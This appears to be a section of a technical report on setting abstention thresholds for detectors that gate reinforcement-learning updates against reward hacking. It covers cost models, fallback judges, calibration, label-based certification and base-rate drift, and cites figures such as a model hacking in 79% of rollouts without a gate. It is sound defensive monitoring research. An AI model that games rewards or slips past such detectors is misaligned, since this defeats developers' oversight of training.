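If the fallback gives uncertain examples the same update as clean ones, abstaining has no flat cost. Its expected cost is pb, the same as for treating the example as clean, so the gate has only one threshold, which should be 0.2. Developers who calculate a band from 0.1 to 0.6 and then train as usual on the examples inside it have in effect set that threshold at 0.6. At p = 0.5, training on an example has an expected cost of 2.0, while intervening would have an expected cost of 0.5.

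A screening gate has the opposite problem if its fallback is to exclude uncertain examples. Examples in the band are then treated the same as those in the act zone, so only the lower threshold has any effect.

If harm is proportional to the size of the update, half-weighting an example gains nothing over screening. It does half the harm of inaction when the example is unwanted and half the harm of false routing when it is clean. Its expected harm is therefore the average of the expected harms of inaction and routing, which can't be lower than both. Half-weighting helps only if halving an update more than halves its harm.

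A penalty gate can also drop uncertain rollouts. A dropped rollout has zero advantage, which usually lies between the positive advantage of a rewarded rollout and the negative advantage of a penalised one. If harm is proportional to the change in advantage, dropping is equivalent to a mixture of rewarding and penalising, so it is no better than the better of the two. Dropping becomes worthwhile if, for instance, pushing the model away from a correct solution is disproportionately worse than failing to reinforce it. Wong and colleagues found that screening harms learning less than penalties do, but they did not test whether the difference is large enough to justify a band.

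Two kinds of fallback clearly differ from both alternatives. Consulting a better judge adds information, and the ordinary update in selective gradient masking (SGTM) lets the removable weights absorb some of what the model learns from an unwanted example.

### When the fallback can also be wrong

Most fallbacks cost more on some examples than on others. Let f₁ be the cost of the fallback when the example is unwanted and f₀ its cost when the example is clean. The expected cost is then pf₁ + (1 − p)f₀, and the same comparisons as before give

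treat as clean if p < f₀ / (f₀ + b − f₁)

intervene if p > (a − f₀) / (a − f₀ + f₁)

A band exists when

f₁/b + f₀/a < 1

This rearranges Pietraszek's general condition. Each term is the share of an error's cost that remains after the fallback. At half weight both shares are ½, so they add up to 1 and the band has no width.

For a second judge, let r be its recall, u its false positive rate and k the cost of asking it. An unwanted example costs k plus b whenever the judge misses it, and a clean one costs k plus a whenever the judge wrongly flags it:

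f₁ = k + (1 − r)b

f₀ = k + ua

Substituting these into the condition gives

r − u > k(a + b) / (ab)

The left side is Youden's index for the judge. A judge whose index is zero can't justify a band even if calls to it are free. With a = 1 and b = 4, a judge that is right on 90% of positives and 90% of negatives has an index of 0.8 and is worth calling if a call costs less than 0.64.

The next table keeps a = 1 and b = 4 and compares several fallbacks, using invented fees. The weaker judge has the 67% recall and 3.5% false positive rate that Wong and colleagues measured for Qwen3 235B on held-out coding responses.

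| Fallback | f₁ | f₀ | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect human check, fee 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| 90% accurate judge, fee 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.62 |
| Weaker judge, fee 0.1 | 1.42 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| Half weight under screening | 2.00 | 0.50 | None |
| Ordinary update under SGTM | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.92 |

The weaker judge rarely flags honest work, so it is useful for examples that are probably clean. But it misses a third of hacks, so above 0.38 the gate should intervene without consulting the judge. These figures optimistically assume that the judge is as accurate on uncertain examples as on others, so developers should measure r and u inside the band.

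The SGTM row uses a leakage of 0.02, the highest that Shilov and colleagues measured, so an unwanted example in the band does 2% of the harm it would do in the clean zone. The cost of 0.10 for a clean example in the band is a guess. The wide band shows why routing can leave so many examples undecided, although the leakage figure comes from small models and labels missing at random.

Doctors face the same choice when they have a fallible test. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) defines a "testing" threshold, below which the doctor withholds treatment, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor treats without testing. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment.

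### Learning to defer

The judge's accuracy can also vary from one example to the next, and research on learning to defer accounts for this in the decision to ask. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) study a classifier that can pass cases to an outside decision-maker. They penalise each pass by the decision-maker's error on that case, and prove that a constant penalty is the special case in which the decision-maker does equally well on everything. In their example, if a classifier is unsure about an unpigmented form of melanoma but the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the classifier should make the decision.

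One of their methods adds two thresholds to an existing classifier after training, which is the same structure as an abstention band. But score thresholds treat all examples with the same score alike. If the judge is unreliable on long responses, as Wong and colleagues' first judge was, a short rollout and a long one with the same detector score may need different fallbacks.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when both errors cost the same and asking is free, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right on that example as the classifier's best guess. If a detector gives p = 0.3, its best guess is "clean" and has a 70% chance of being right, so the gate should ask any judge that is at least 70% reliable on that kind of rollout. If each query has a fee, the judge must be more reliable than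 that. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferring as one amount for a wrong expert answer plus a fixed fee. A gate needs separate amounts for the judge's misses and false flags, because they do different damage.

Mozannar and Sontag also argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their constructed example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, but a linear classifier trained on everyone classifies neither group well. If trained with the deferral rule, it can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. A linear probe has the same limited capacity, so it could in principle specialise in the hacks that the judge misses. Joint training would require the judge's verdicts on the probe's training examples, and it would fit the probe to the current costs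 of error.

### Estimating the costs from trial runs

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that practitioners usually don't know the costs that these rules require. None of the gated-training experiments described so far reports a or b. Developers can estimate both costs in an environment where they know the true labels, because they can make errors on purpose there.

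The developers would start several short runs from the same checkpoint, one with perfect labels and each of the others with a known number of added errors of one kind. Suppose that 1,000 extra false routings lower the final solve rate by 1 percentage point, and 500 extra missed hacks raise the final hacking rate by 1 point. The developers must also decide how to weigh the two outcomes. If they count a point of hacking as twice as bad as a lost point of solve rate, a missed hack costs 2/500 = 0.004 and a false routing costs 1/1,000 = 0.001, which gives the 4 to 1 ratio used above. Two more runs, one sending known clean examples to the fallback and the other sending known unwanted examples, would give f₀ and f₁.

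Such estimates of b will be noisy if most runs either stay clean or break out, as they did in Wong and colleagues' 2025 round. If a given number of missed hacks makes one run in ten break out to 50% hacking, the average harm is 5 percentage points. But three trial runs would have a 73% chance of all staying clean, in which case the developers would conclude that b is zero. Short trials can also end before a slow breakout becomes visible.

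A threshold depends on the harm of one more error, but even a precise estimate gives only the average harm per error, and the two can differ greatly. In *Countdown-Code*, removing the roughly 190 cheating examples lowered the later hacking rate by an average of about half a percentage point per example. But if 56 examples would have been enough to cause the same hacking rate, removing the first 130 would have had no effect, and removing the rest would have produced the whole reduction.

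The harm from a missed hack therefore depends on how many others the gate misses. It may be small while hacks are too rare to spread, large near the point where they take off, and small again once nearly every rollout is a hack. A hack missed in the final steps also does less harm, because it has little training left to influence. The harm from false routing changes during training too. Early on, a group may contain only one real solution, and losing it removes the whole positive signal for that problem.

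This makes it useful to keep the detector's probabilities separate from the costs. Peale and colleagues designed their router so that developers can change the loss, the judge's fee or the abstention penalty without retraining it. If a gate's scores are calibrated, developers only need to recalculate its two thresholds when the costs change. They can also set different costs for different rollouts, with b close to zero for failed rollouts and much higher for passing ones.

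In Pietraszek's simulations, the number of abstentions was very sensitive to the assumed cost of abstaining. When the costs are too uncertain to use, he suggests setting a maximum share of abstentions and minimising the cost of errors on everything else. If reviewers can check 20 of every 256 rollouts, the maximum is 7.8%. He also describes the reverse, which is to fix an acceptable error cost and abstain as little as possible. Both methods leave out the cost of whatever happens inside the band, so they can't be used to judge whether the fallback is worthwhile.

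### When the detector is overconfident

The formulas apply to true probabilities, but an overconfident detector's scores are too close to 0 or 1. Suppose the detector doubles the log-odds of every example, which squares the odds. An example with a true probability of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, so the detector gives it odds of 1 to 16, or a score of about 0.06.

With the thresholds still at 0.1 and 0.6, the gate makes these choices:

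| True p | Reported score | Gate's choice and expected cost | Best choice and expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | Treat as clean, 0.20 | Treat as clean, 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.06 | Treat as clean, 0.80 | Fallback, 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 | Fallback, 0.40 | Fallback, 0.40 |
| 0.57 | 0.64 | Intervene, 0.43 | Fallback, 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | Intervene, 0.20 | Intervene, 0.20 |

A reported probability of 0.1 corresponds to a true probability of 0.25, and a reported 0.6 to a true 0.55, so the effective band runs only from 0.25 to 0.55. Most of the harm occurs at the lower edge, where the gate trains normally on examples that have up to a 25% chance of being hacks.

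Recalibration corrects this by using labelled examples to learn a function that converts scores into probabilities. Here the function only has to halve the log-odds. Developers could instead leave the scores alone and move the thresholds from the intended 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.012 and 0.69. For a judge that gives whole-number marks, they can replace each mark with the share of labelled examples at that mark that were hacks. If 22 of 40 rollouts marked 7 were hacks, a mark of 7 converts to a probability of 0.55, which falls in the band. Statistical guarantees address how far to trust a frequency based on 40 labels.

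*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that all that matters is which side of each threshold a score falls on, so scores don't have to be accurate everywhere. If a detector reports 0.95 when the true probability is 0.8, the gate makes the same decision as long as both values are on the same side of each threshold. Labels are therefore most valuable near the two thresholds.

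Pietraszek's method doesn't use probabilities. It plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and finds the points where the curve has the slopes set by the error costs and the base rate. With the costs above and the example batch's 7 clean rollouts for every rigged one, the slopes are 10.5 for the act threshold and 0.78 for the clean threshold. Developers lower the act threshold until another percentage point of false positives adds less than 10.5 points of recall, and the clean threshold until it adds less than 0.78 points. Both slopes include the factor of 7, so they apply only at the current base rate.

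*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Tuning the two edges of the abstention band directly on labelled data follows the same idea.

None of these corrections can separate examples that the detector scores alike. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) explains why calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. Suppose the detector gives a score of 0.01 to 98 honest solutions and to 2 hacks of a kind it never recognises. Recalibration would correctly raise that score to 0.02, but all 100 rollouts would still fall in the clean zone.

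## Certifying a threshold with labelled examples

The cost formulas give the right edges only if the developers know how often the detector is wrong near those edges, which they must estimate from a limited number of labels. In the earlier example, 22 of 40 rollouts marked 7 were hacks, but the true share could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.7. An act edge of 0.6 falls inside that range, so 40 labels can't settle which zone the mark belongs in. Several statistical methods choose a threshold from labelled examples and guarantee a limit on its error rate. The number of labels a gate needs depends on which error rate the method limits and how strong the guarantee is.

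### The risk–coverage curve

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named the risk–coverage trade-off and analysed it for the noise-free case, where every example has one settled label.

The table below shows the trade-off between coverage and selective risk at the act edge for ten invented rollouts with audited labels. Lowering the threshold past a rollout's score adds it to the act zone. Coverage is the share of the ten rollouts in the act zone, and selective risk is the share of rollouts in that zone that are clean.

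| Score | Audited label | Coverage | Clean rollouts in the act zone | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Rigged | 10% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| 0.95 | Rigged | 20% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| 0.91 | Clean | 30% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| 0.88 | Rigged | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.84 | Rigged | 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.79 | Rigged | 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.71 | Clean | 70% | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| 0.64 | Rigged | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
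| 0.55 | Clean | 90% | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| 0.52 | Clean | 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Plotted against coverage, risk starts at zero, jumps to 33% at the third rollout, falls to 17% at 60% coverage, rises briefly at 70%, and ends at 40%. A stricter threshold is not always safer, because raising it from just below 0.79 to just below 0.91 halves the act zone and doubles the risk.

Developers who will accept a risk of up to 20% would set the threshold just below 0.79, which gives the largest act zone within that limit. But the 17% risk estimate at that threshold comes from only six rollouts, and the developers picked the threshold because its estimate fell within the limit.

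### Selection with guaranteed risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* deals with both problems in a short search. The developers choose a risk limit and a failure probability δ, such as 5%, and label m random examples. The search then runs as follows:

1. Sort the labelled examples by the detector's confidence and put the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the examples above the threshold, n, and the errors among them, e.
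3. Find the error rate b at which e or fewer errors in n examples would have a probability of only δ/k, where k is log₂ m rounded up:

   Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k

4. If b is below the limit, lower the threshold to accept more examples. If not, raise it. Each move halves the remaining range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has tried k thresholds, then return the last one with its b.

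With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among accepted examples is at most b at every threshold the search tried. If the detector ranks examples badly, b at the final threshold can still exceed the limit, so developers should check it. If it does, they can return to the most recent threshold that passed, which the same guarantee covers.

In the paper's experiments, δ was 0.001. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, a network with an overall error rate of about 6.5% met a 1% limit by classifying only 79% of the images. Its error rate on those was 0.92%. On the harder CIFAR-100, the same type of network could classify only 21% of the images under a 2% limit. The guarantee doesn't improve a weak detector, which needs a wider abstention band to meet the same limit.

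### How many labels the act zone needs

For a single threshold fixed in advance, k is 1. If the audit finds no errors, the equation in step 3 reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. A 1% limit at 95% confidence requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be at least 299. Developers can therefore certify at most 1% false routing if they audit 299 random act-zone rollouts and all are hacks. With one error they need 473 audited rollouts, and with two they need 628. If they instead search for a threshold over 1,000 labelled examples, they make 10 tries, and a threshold needs 528 examples above it with no errors.

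A detector has to be much better than the limit to pass the shortest audit reliably. If 0.5% of its act zone is clean, an audit of 299 examples from that zone has only a 22% chance of being error-free. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

The 1% here is the share of act-zone rollouts that are clean, or one minus precision. The example batch from the start of the report has 24 act-zone rollouts per step, so 299 audits would take 13 steps even if developers audited every act-zone rollout, and the model changes during those steps. Certifying the false positive rate is easier because clean rollouts are plentiful. Developers can label 299 of them and check that none score above the threshold. They could also take them from an environment without the loophole, provided its rollouts resemble the ones in training.

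### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

A test at 95% confidence has up to a 5% chance of certifying a bad threshold. If developers test many thresholds and keep whichever passes, the chance of certifying a bad one grows. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false certification in N independent tests, each with a δ chance of error, as 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ, which is 64% for 20 tests at 5%. Tests on the same labels are not independent, so the real figure is usually lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

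Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) turn this into a general method in *Learn then Test*. For each threshold on a list, they calculate how likely the audit was to find so few errors if the true risk were exactly at the limit. They certify a threshold if this probability is small enough after correcting for the length of the list. The simplest correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each test uses a significance level of 0.05%, and a 1% limit requires 757 examples without an error.

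Fixed-sequence testing needs fewer labels. The developers order the thresholds before looking at the labels, usually from strictest to loosest, then test each at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

A threshold with fewer than 299 labelled examples above it can't pass a 1% limit at 95% confidence, so a sequence that starts there stops immediately. In their image experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds with fewer than 25 accepted examples. That was enough for their limit of 15% at 90% confidence, which 15 examples without an error can meet.

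The method can also certify both edges of a band together. Each candidate is a pair of thresholds, and it passes only if there is strong enough evidence that it meets both error limits. The guarantee holds for all the certified pairs at once, so developers can use the same labels to choose any of them, such as the pair with the narrowest band.

### Limiting the average instead

Conformal risk control needs fewer labels but gives a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assign each labelled example a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. (The method also works for other upper limits.) They then choose the least cautious threshold for which

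(total loss on n examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the limit. The extra 1 treats the next, unseen example as a certain failure. For the act edge, the labelled examples could be clean rollouts, each with a loss of 1 if it scores above the threshold. With 199 of them and a 5% limit, up to nine may score above it. With 99 and a 1% limit, none may. For the clean edge, the developers would use known hacks and count those that fall in the clean zone.

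The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next example is at most α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this expectation is over both the calibration data and the new example, so a particular set of labels can produce a threshold that is too loose. If the developers set the threshold at the highest of 99 clean scores, the actual false positive rate averages 1%, but it has a 37% chance of being above 1% and a 5% chance of being above 3%. With 299 clean scores, the chance of exceeding 1% falls to 5%.

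Selective risk does not fit this method directly, because a more cautious threshold can raise it, as in the ten-rollout table. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the guarantee can then fail by an arbitrary amount, and gives a repair that replaces each example's loss with the highest value it reaches at that threshold or any more cautious one. The repair is useless for selective risk, which is usually written as a loss by giving each abstention a loss of α. The gate abstains on each example at some more cautious threshold, so the repaired loss is never below α. The extra 1 then pushes the average over the limit at every threshold, and the gate abstains on everything.

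*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a second version that adjusts only the average curve and leaves out the extra 1. With a 20% limit on the ten rollouts, the second version would stop after two, before the jump to 33%. The second version's guarantee holds only as the number of labels becomes very large.

In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) found a better solution, which is to tighten the limit according to how much the result depends on any single label. With 1,000 labelled ImageNet photographs and a 90% accuracy target, the correction was only 0.6 percentage points. It raised accuracy from slightly below 90% to slightly above, while Learn then Test was much more cautious. Angelopoulos estimates the size of the correction by resampling the labels, and notes that this estimate has no proof yet. A detector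 whose error rate stays close to the limit over a wide range of scores would need a larger correction, because removing one label could move the threshold a long way.

| Method | What it limits | Strength of the guarantee | Labels for a 1% limit if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Error rate among accepted examples | Holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of labelled examples | 528 above the threshold, when searching 1,000 at 95% confidence |
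| Learn then Test | Any chosen error rate, or several at once | Holds with probability 1 − δ for all certified thresholds together | 299 above the first threshold, when testing in a fixed order at 95% confidence |
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss on the next example | Holds on average over calibration sets and new examples | 99 |

### When hacks are too rare to count

Suppose 0.09% of rollouts are hacks early in a run. An audit of 1,000 random rollouts finds 0.9 hacks on average and has a 41% chance of finding none. If the audit finds one hack and the detector caught it, the developers can say with 95% confidence only that recall is above 5%. To show with the same confidence that recall is at least 90%, they need to find 29 hacks, and the detector must have caught all of them. Finding 29 takes about 32,000 random audits, which is every rollout from 126 training steps with 256 rollouts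 each. Random audits can't measure recall while hacks are rare, which is when developers most need to know it. Sampling some score ranges more heavily helps, but most missed hacks are among the many low-scoring rollouts.

A certificate for the clean zone doesn't solve this. At that base rate, a detector that catches no hacks leaves a clean zone with 0.09% hacks, which would usually pass a 1% limit. For the act zone, a similar requirement is too hard to meet. Even with perfect recall, the detector could flag at most about one clean rollout in 110,000 if 99% of the act zone must be hacks. Early in a run, a limit on the false positive rate is more realistic.

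### Spending expert labels on uncertain items

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) addresses the related problem of labelling a fixed dataset so that, with probability at least 1 − α, the share of wrong labels is at most ε. An AI model provides a label and an uncertainty score for each item, and experts can supply the correct label at a cost.

One method for choosing which AI labels to keep starts with expert labels for a small random sample. For each possible uncertainty cutoff, this sample is used to calculate an upper bound on the errors that would remain if the AI's labels below the cutoff were kept. Experts then label every item at or above the lowest cutoff where the bound exceeds the error tolerance ε. A gate could use the same procedure to decide which rollouts to send to human reviewers.

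This procedure tests many cutoffs without a correction for multiple testing. The error rate is measured over the whole dataset, so keeping more AI labels can never lower it. The true error rate therefore first exceeds ε at a single cutoff, and the procedure can fail only if its bound at that cutoff is wrong.

The guarantee covers the average error in that one dataset. It doesn't depend on where the data came from or how good the uncertainty scores are, though poor scores make the procedure more expensive. So it would hold for a saved batch of rollouts even if the model had been changing. But it doesn't cover later batches, and the error rate among the AI's own labels can exceed ε. With 10,000 rollouts and ε = 1%, up to 100 labels can be wrong. If the AI labels 8,000 of the rollouts, all 100 errors could be among them, which is an error rate of 1.25%.

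A low average error also doesn't imply good recall when hacks are rare. One of the bounds that Candès and colleagues suggest is unsafe when errors are rare. It is the sample's mean error plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If the sample contains no errors, both are zero, so the procedure would accept every AI label. A gate should instead use the bounds they mention that are valid for small samples.

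### What a changing model breaks

The methods for choosing a reusable threshold all need the labelled and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Selection with guaranteed risk and Learn then Test make the stronger assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution. Reinforcement learning breaks exchangeability even if the detector stays frozen, because the model writing rollouts at step 200 differs from the one that wrote the rollouts audited at step 50. Developers therefore have to keep recertifying the threshold during the run.

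Repeated attempts at one problem are also not independent. Labelling all 16 attempts at each of 19 problems gives 304 labels, but if attempts at the same problem usually succeed or cheat together, these labels provide much less evidence than 299 independent ones. Auditing one attempt per problem avoids this dependence.

A shift in the inputs does not always raise the error rate among accepted answers. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions about videos and accepted only its more confident answers. This cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, at 63.7% coverage. Ortiz then reduced the number of frames from 18 to 6. The model's median confidence stayed at 0.9, which Ortiz takes as evidence that its confidence did not reflect how much information had been lost. The same threshold still gave an error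 rate of about 9%, but coverage fell to 53.7%, so abstention compensated for more of the shift than the unchanged median would lead one to expect.

*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a gate. It built a detector for written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer, and gave the detector a certified abstention rule. The detector had to abstain on 51% of cases to keep its guarantee, which holds only for large samples. Existing detectors' AUC fell by at least 0.15 when they were moved to new material. However, over 80% of the changes in verdict came from random seeds and would have occurred without any shift. Combining four seeds of a detector gave most of the benefit of SIFT's special training, so averaging several runs may be an easy way to make a gate's verdicts more stable before widening its abstention band.

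### Guarantees under an arbitrary shift

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow the new examples to come from any distribution, or even from an adversary who knows the classifier. Their method trains a classifier on labelled data. It then looks for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new examples, and abstains where the two disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

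This approach suits reinforcement learning particularly well because training repeats a hack that the detector misses, much as an adversary can keep exploiting a single mistake. A rule applied to each example separately can't detect this repetition, but a method applied to all the new examples together can flag a dense, unfamiliar cluster as suspicious.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

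- The same rule determines the correct label for old and new examples.
- That rule belongs to a known family of classifiers with limited flexibility, which researchers measure by its VC dimension, d.
- The method has a large set of unlabelled new examples before it decides where to abstain.

With n labelled and n unlabelled examples, the error rate on new examples plus the abstention rate on old ones is then at most of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. The abstention rate can be higher on new examples than on old ones by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the model's behaviour has changed completely, the guarantee can therefore hold even when the classifier abstains on every new example. If even the best classifier in the family has an error rate of η, no method can guarantee errors and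 abstentions below the order of √η, which is 10% for η = 1%.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, keep these assumptions but give abstention a fixed cost c, relative to a cost of 1 for an error. They choose where to abstain by minimising the worst loss that any classifier consistent with the training labels would imply. The expected loss is then at most

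c × (total variation distance) + 2d log₂(3n) / n

If 10% of new rollouts are of a kind that never appeared in the labelled data, the rest are distributed as before, and abstaining has a loss of 0.4, the shift adds 0.04 to the bound. The second term is the main problem for a gate. A linear probe on 4,096 activations has a VC dimension of 4,097, so reducing that term to 0.05 requires almost 4 million labelled examples. With 10,000 examples, the bound is above 12, although the loss can't exceed 1.

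The first assumption may also fail for a probe. Training changes the model's weights, so the same activations may no longer correspond to the same correct label. A classifier that reads only text avoids this problem unless the developers change their definition of a hack.

### Uneven errors across types of example

A low average error can hide a high error rate on one type of example, and abstention can widen the gap. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets where classifiers rely on misleading cues. Average accuracy improved on all five as the classifier abstained more, but on CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage to 50% raised accuracy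 from 65% to 75% on the worst group, but from 77% to 95% on the next-worst.

Jones and colleagues explain this by plotting the classifier's confidence, with correct predictions as positive values and wrong ones as negative. Abstention removes the examples near zero, which for most groups include many of the errors. The worst groups have unusually many confident errors, which lie far below zero, so abstention can remove more of their correct predictions than their wrong ones.

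For a gate, the worst group might be honest programs that define their own test helper. Suppose the detector is wrong on 90 of 900 ordinary rollouts and 40 of 100 programs with helpers. After adding an abstention band, it classifies only 500 ordinary rollouts, with 10 errors, and 40 programs with helpers, with 20 errors. The overall error rate falls from 13% to 5.6%, but the rate for programs with helpers rises from 40% to 50%. If the errors on programs with helpers are false routings, training still penalises or removes that style of honest work, even though the gate's average error rate is much lower.

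A certificate for the whole act zone doesn't prevent this. If one type makes up 1% of the zone, every example of that type could be a false routing without exceeding a 1% limit. Certifying five types separately, with 95% confidence in all five results together, takes 459 error-free examples of each type, or 2,295 in total.

Jones and colleagues had better results when they trained the classifier with group DRO, a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. This brought the groups' accuracies close together before any abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. The method needs group labels during training, so the developers of a gate would have to identify the vulnerable types of rollout in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven abstention can do harm, and recommend collecting more varied training data where possible. For this gate,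 that would mean more labelled programs with test helpers.

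## Keeping the thresholds valid as the data change

A certificate describes the rollouts that the developers labelled, and training soon replaces them with different ones. Three things can change in the process:

- The base rate can rise or fall while hacks and clean rollouts each look the same as before.
- The scores within a class can move. The model may find a kind of hack that the detector scores lower, or its honest code may come to include more test helpers, which the detector scores higher.
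- If the detector is a probe that reads the activations of the model in training, every update changes its inputs, so the same text can get a different score at step 200 than at step 50.

A saved set of labelled rollouts helps developers tell whether the probe's inputs, the hacks or the base rate have changed. If they run the saved text through the current model and the probe's scores move, the probe's inputs have changed. (A text classifier would give identical scores.) If the saved scores stay the same but newly labelled hacks score lower than the saved ones, the hacks themselves have changed. If neither set of scores has changed and the detector still flags more rollouts, the base rate has probably risen. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the starting model keeps its score for any given text constant, but this requires a second pass over every rollout and doesn't help with new kinds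 of hack.

### One detector at three base rates

Take a detector with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and suppose that neither ever changes. At a base rate of π, its precision is

precision = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.05(1 − π))

In Wong and colleagues' 2025 experiment, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of rollouts before training and hacked in 79% after training without a gate. The table applies the formula to those two rates and one in between, for batches of 256 rollouts.

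| Base rate | 0.09% | 20% | 79% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks flagged | 0.2 | 46 | 182 |
| Clean rollouts flagged | 12.8 | 10.2 | 2.7 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 82% | 98.5% |
| Chance that an unflagged rollout is a hack | 0.01% | 2.6% | 28% |
| Likelihood ratio needed for a probability of 0.1 | 123 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood ratio needed for a probability of 0.6 | 1,665 | 6 | 0.4 |

The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more often hacks get that score than clean rollouts do. Multiplying the odds of a hack before seeing the score by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5, so reaching it takes a ratio of

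1.5 × (1 − π) / π

The gate should intervene at the lowest base rate only if a score is at least 1,665 times as common among hacks as among clean rollouts, but at the highest base rate it should intervene even if the score is somewhat more common among clean rollouts.

A flag from this detector has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.05 = 18, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of about 0.1. With band edges at 0.1 and 0.6, as in the earlier cost example, both flagged and unflagged rollouts start in the clean zone. Flagged rollouts enter the band when the base rate reaches 0.6%, and the act zone when it reaches 7.7%. Above 51%, even unflagged rollouts belong in the band.

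Ignoring every flag at the start lets the first hacks through. But with no fallback available, intervening on a rollout that has a 1.6% chance of being a hack is worthwhile only if a missed hack does at least 62 times as much harm as a false flag. That may be true if a few early hacks can set off a breakout. Developers who use a fixed score threshold from the first step are in effect assuming that a missed hack is that harmful.

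### What each remedy assumes

| Remedy | New labels | Assumption | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the score threshold | None | The base rate and the scores within each class stay the same | The probability at the threshold changes with the base rate |
| Flag a fixed share of rollouts | None | The base rate and the ranking of rollouts stay the same | Misses most hacks once they are common |
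| Correct for the base rate | None | The scores within each class stay the same | Mistakes a change in the detector's accuracy for a change in the base rate |
| Recalibrate on audits | Periodic | Little changes between audits | Reacts late |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Continual | None, for the long-run average | Allows bursts of errors |

A fixed score threshold keeps the false positive rate steady as long as the scores of clean rollouts don't change, but it can't keep precision steady.

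If changes in the model's activations raise all of a probe's scores but leave their order intact, flagging a fixed share, such as the top 5%, still selects the same rollouts. But 5% is 13 rollouts per batch however many hacks there are, so at a base rate of 79%, the gate could catch at most 13 of about 202 hacks.

### Correcting for the base rate

In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a standard way to adjust a calibrated classifier to a new base rate. It multiplies the odds from the classifier by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones:

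new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here π₀ is the base rate in the calibration data and π₁ is the current one. Suppose the developers calibrated the detector at a base rate of 12.5%. A score of 0.6 then becomes 0.91 if half of the current rollouts are hacks. If only 1% are, it becomes 0.096, which is just inside the clean zone.

The developers can estimate π₁ without labels. They correct every score in a batch from the old base rate to the current estimate, average the corrected probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeat until the estimate settles. If 40% of rollouts are hacks, the detector described above flags 39% of all rollouts. Starting from 12.5%, the estimates are 29%, 37% and 39%, and then they converge on 40%.

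Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018, needs only the detector's decisions and its known error rates. For a yes-or-no detector, it reduces to

π₁ = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

With 39% flagged, the estimated base rate is (0.39 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.40. The denominator is Youden's index, which is small for a weak detector and makes the estimate noisy. Even this fairly strong detector can't measure a very low base rate. At a base rate of 0.09%, the estimate from one batch typically varies by 1.6 percentage points, and an average over 100 batches still varies by 0.16 points.

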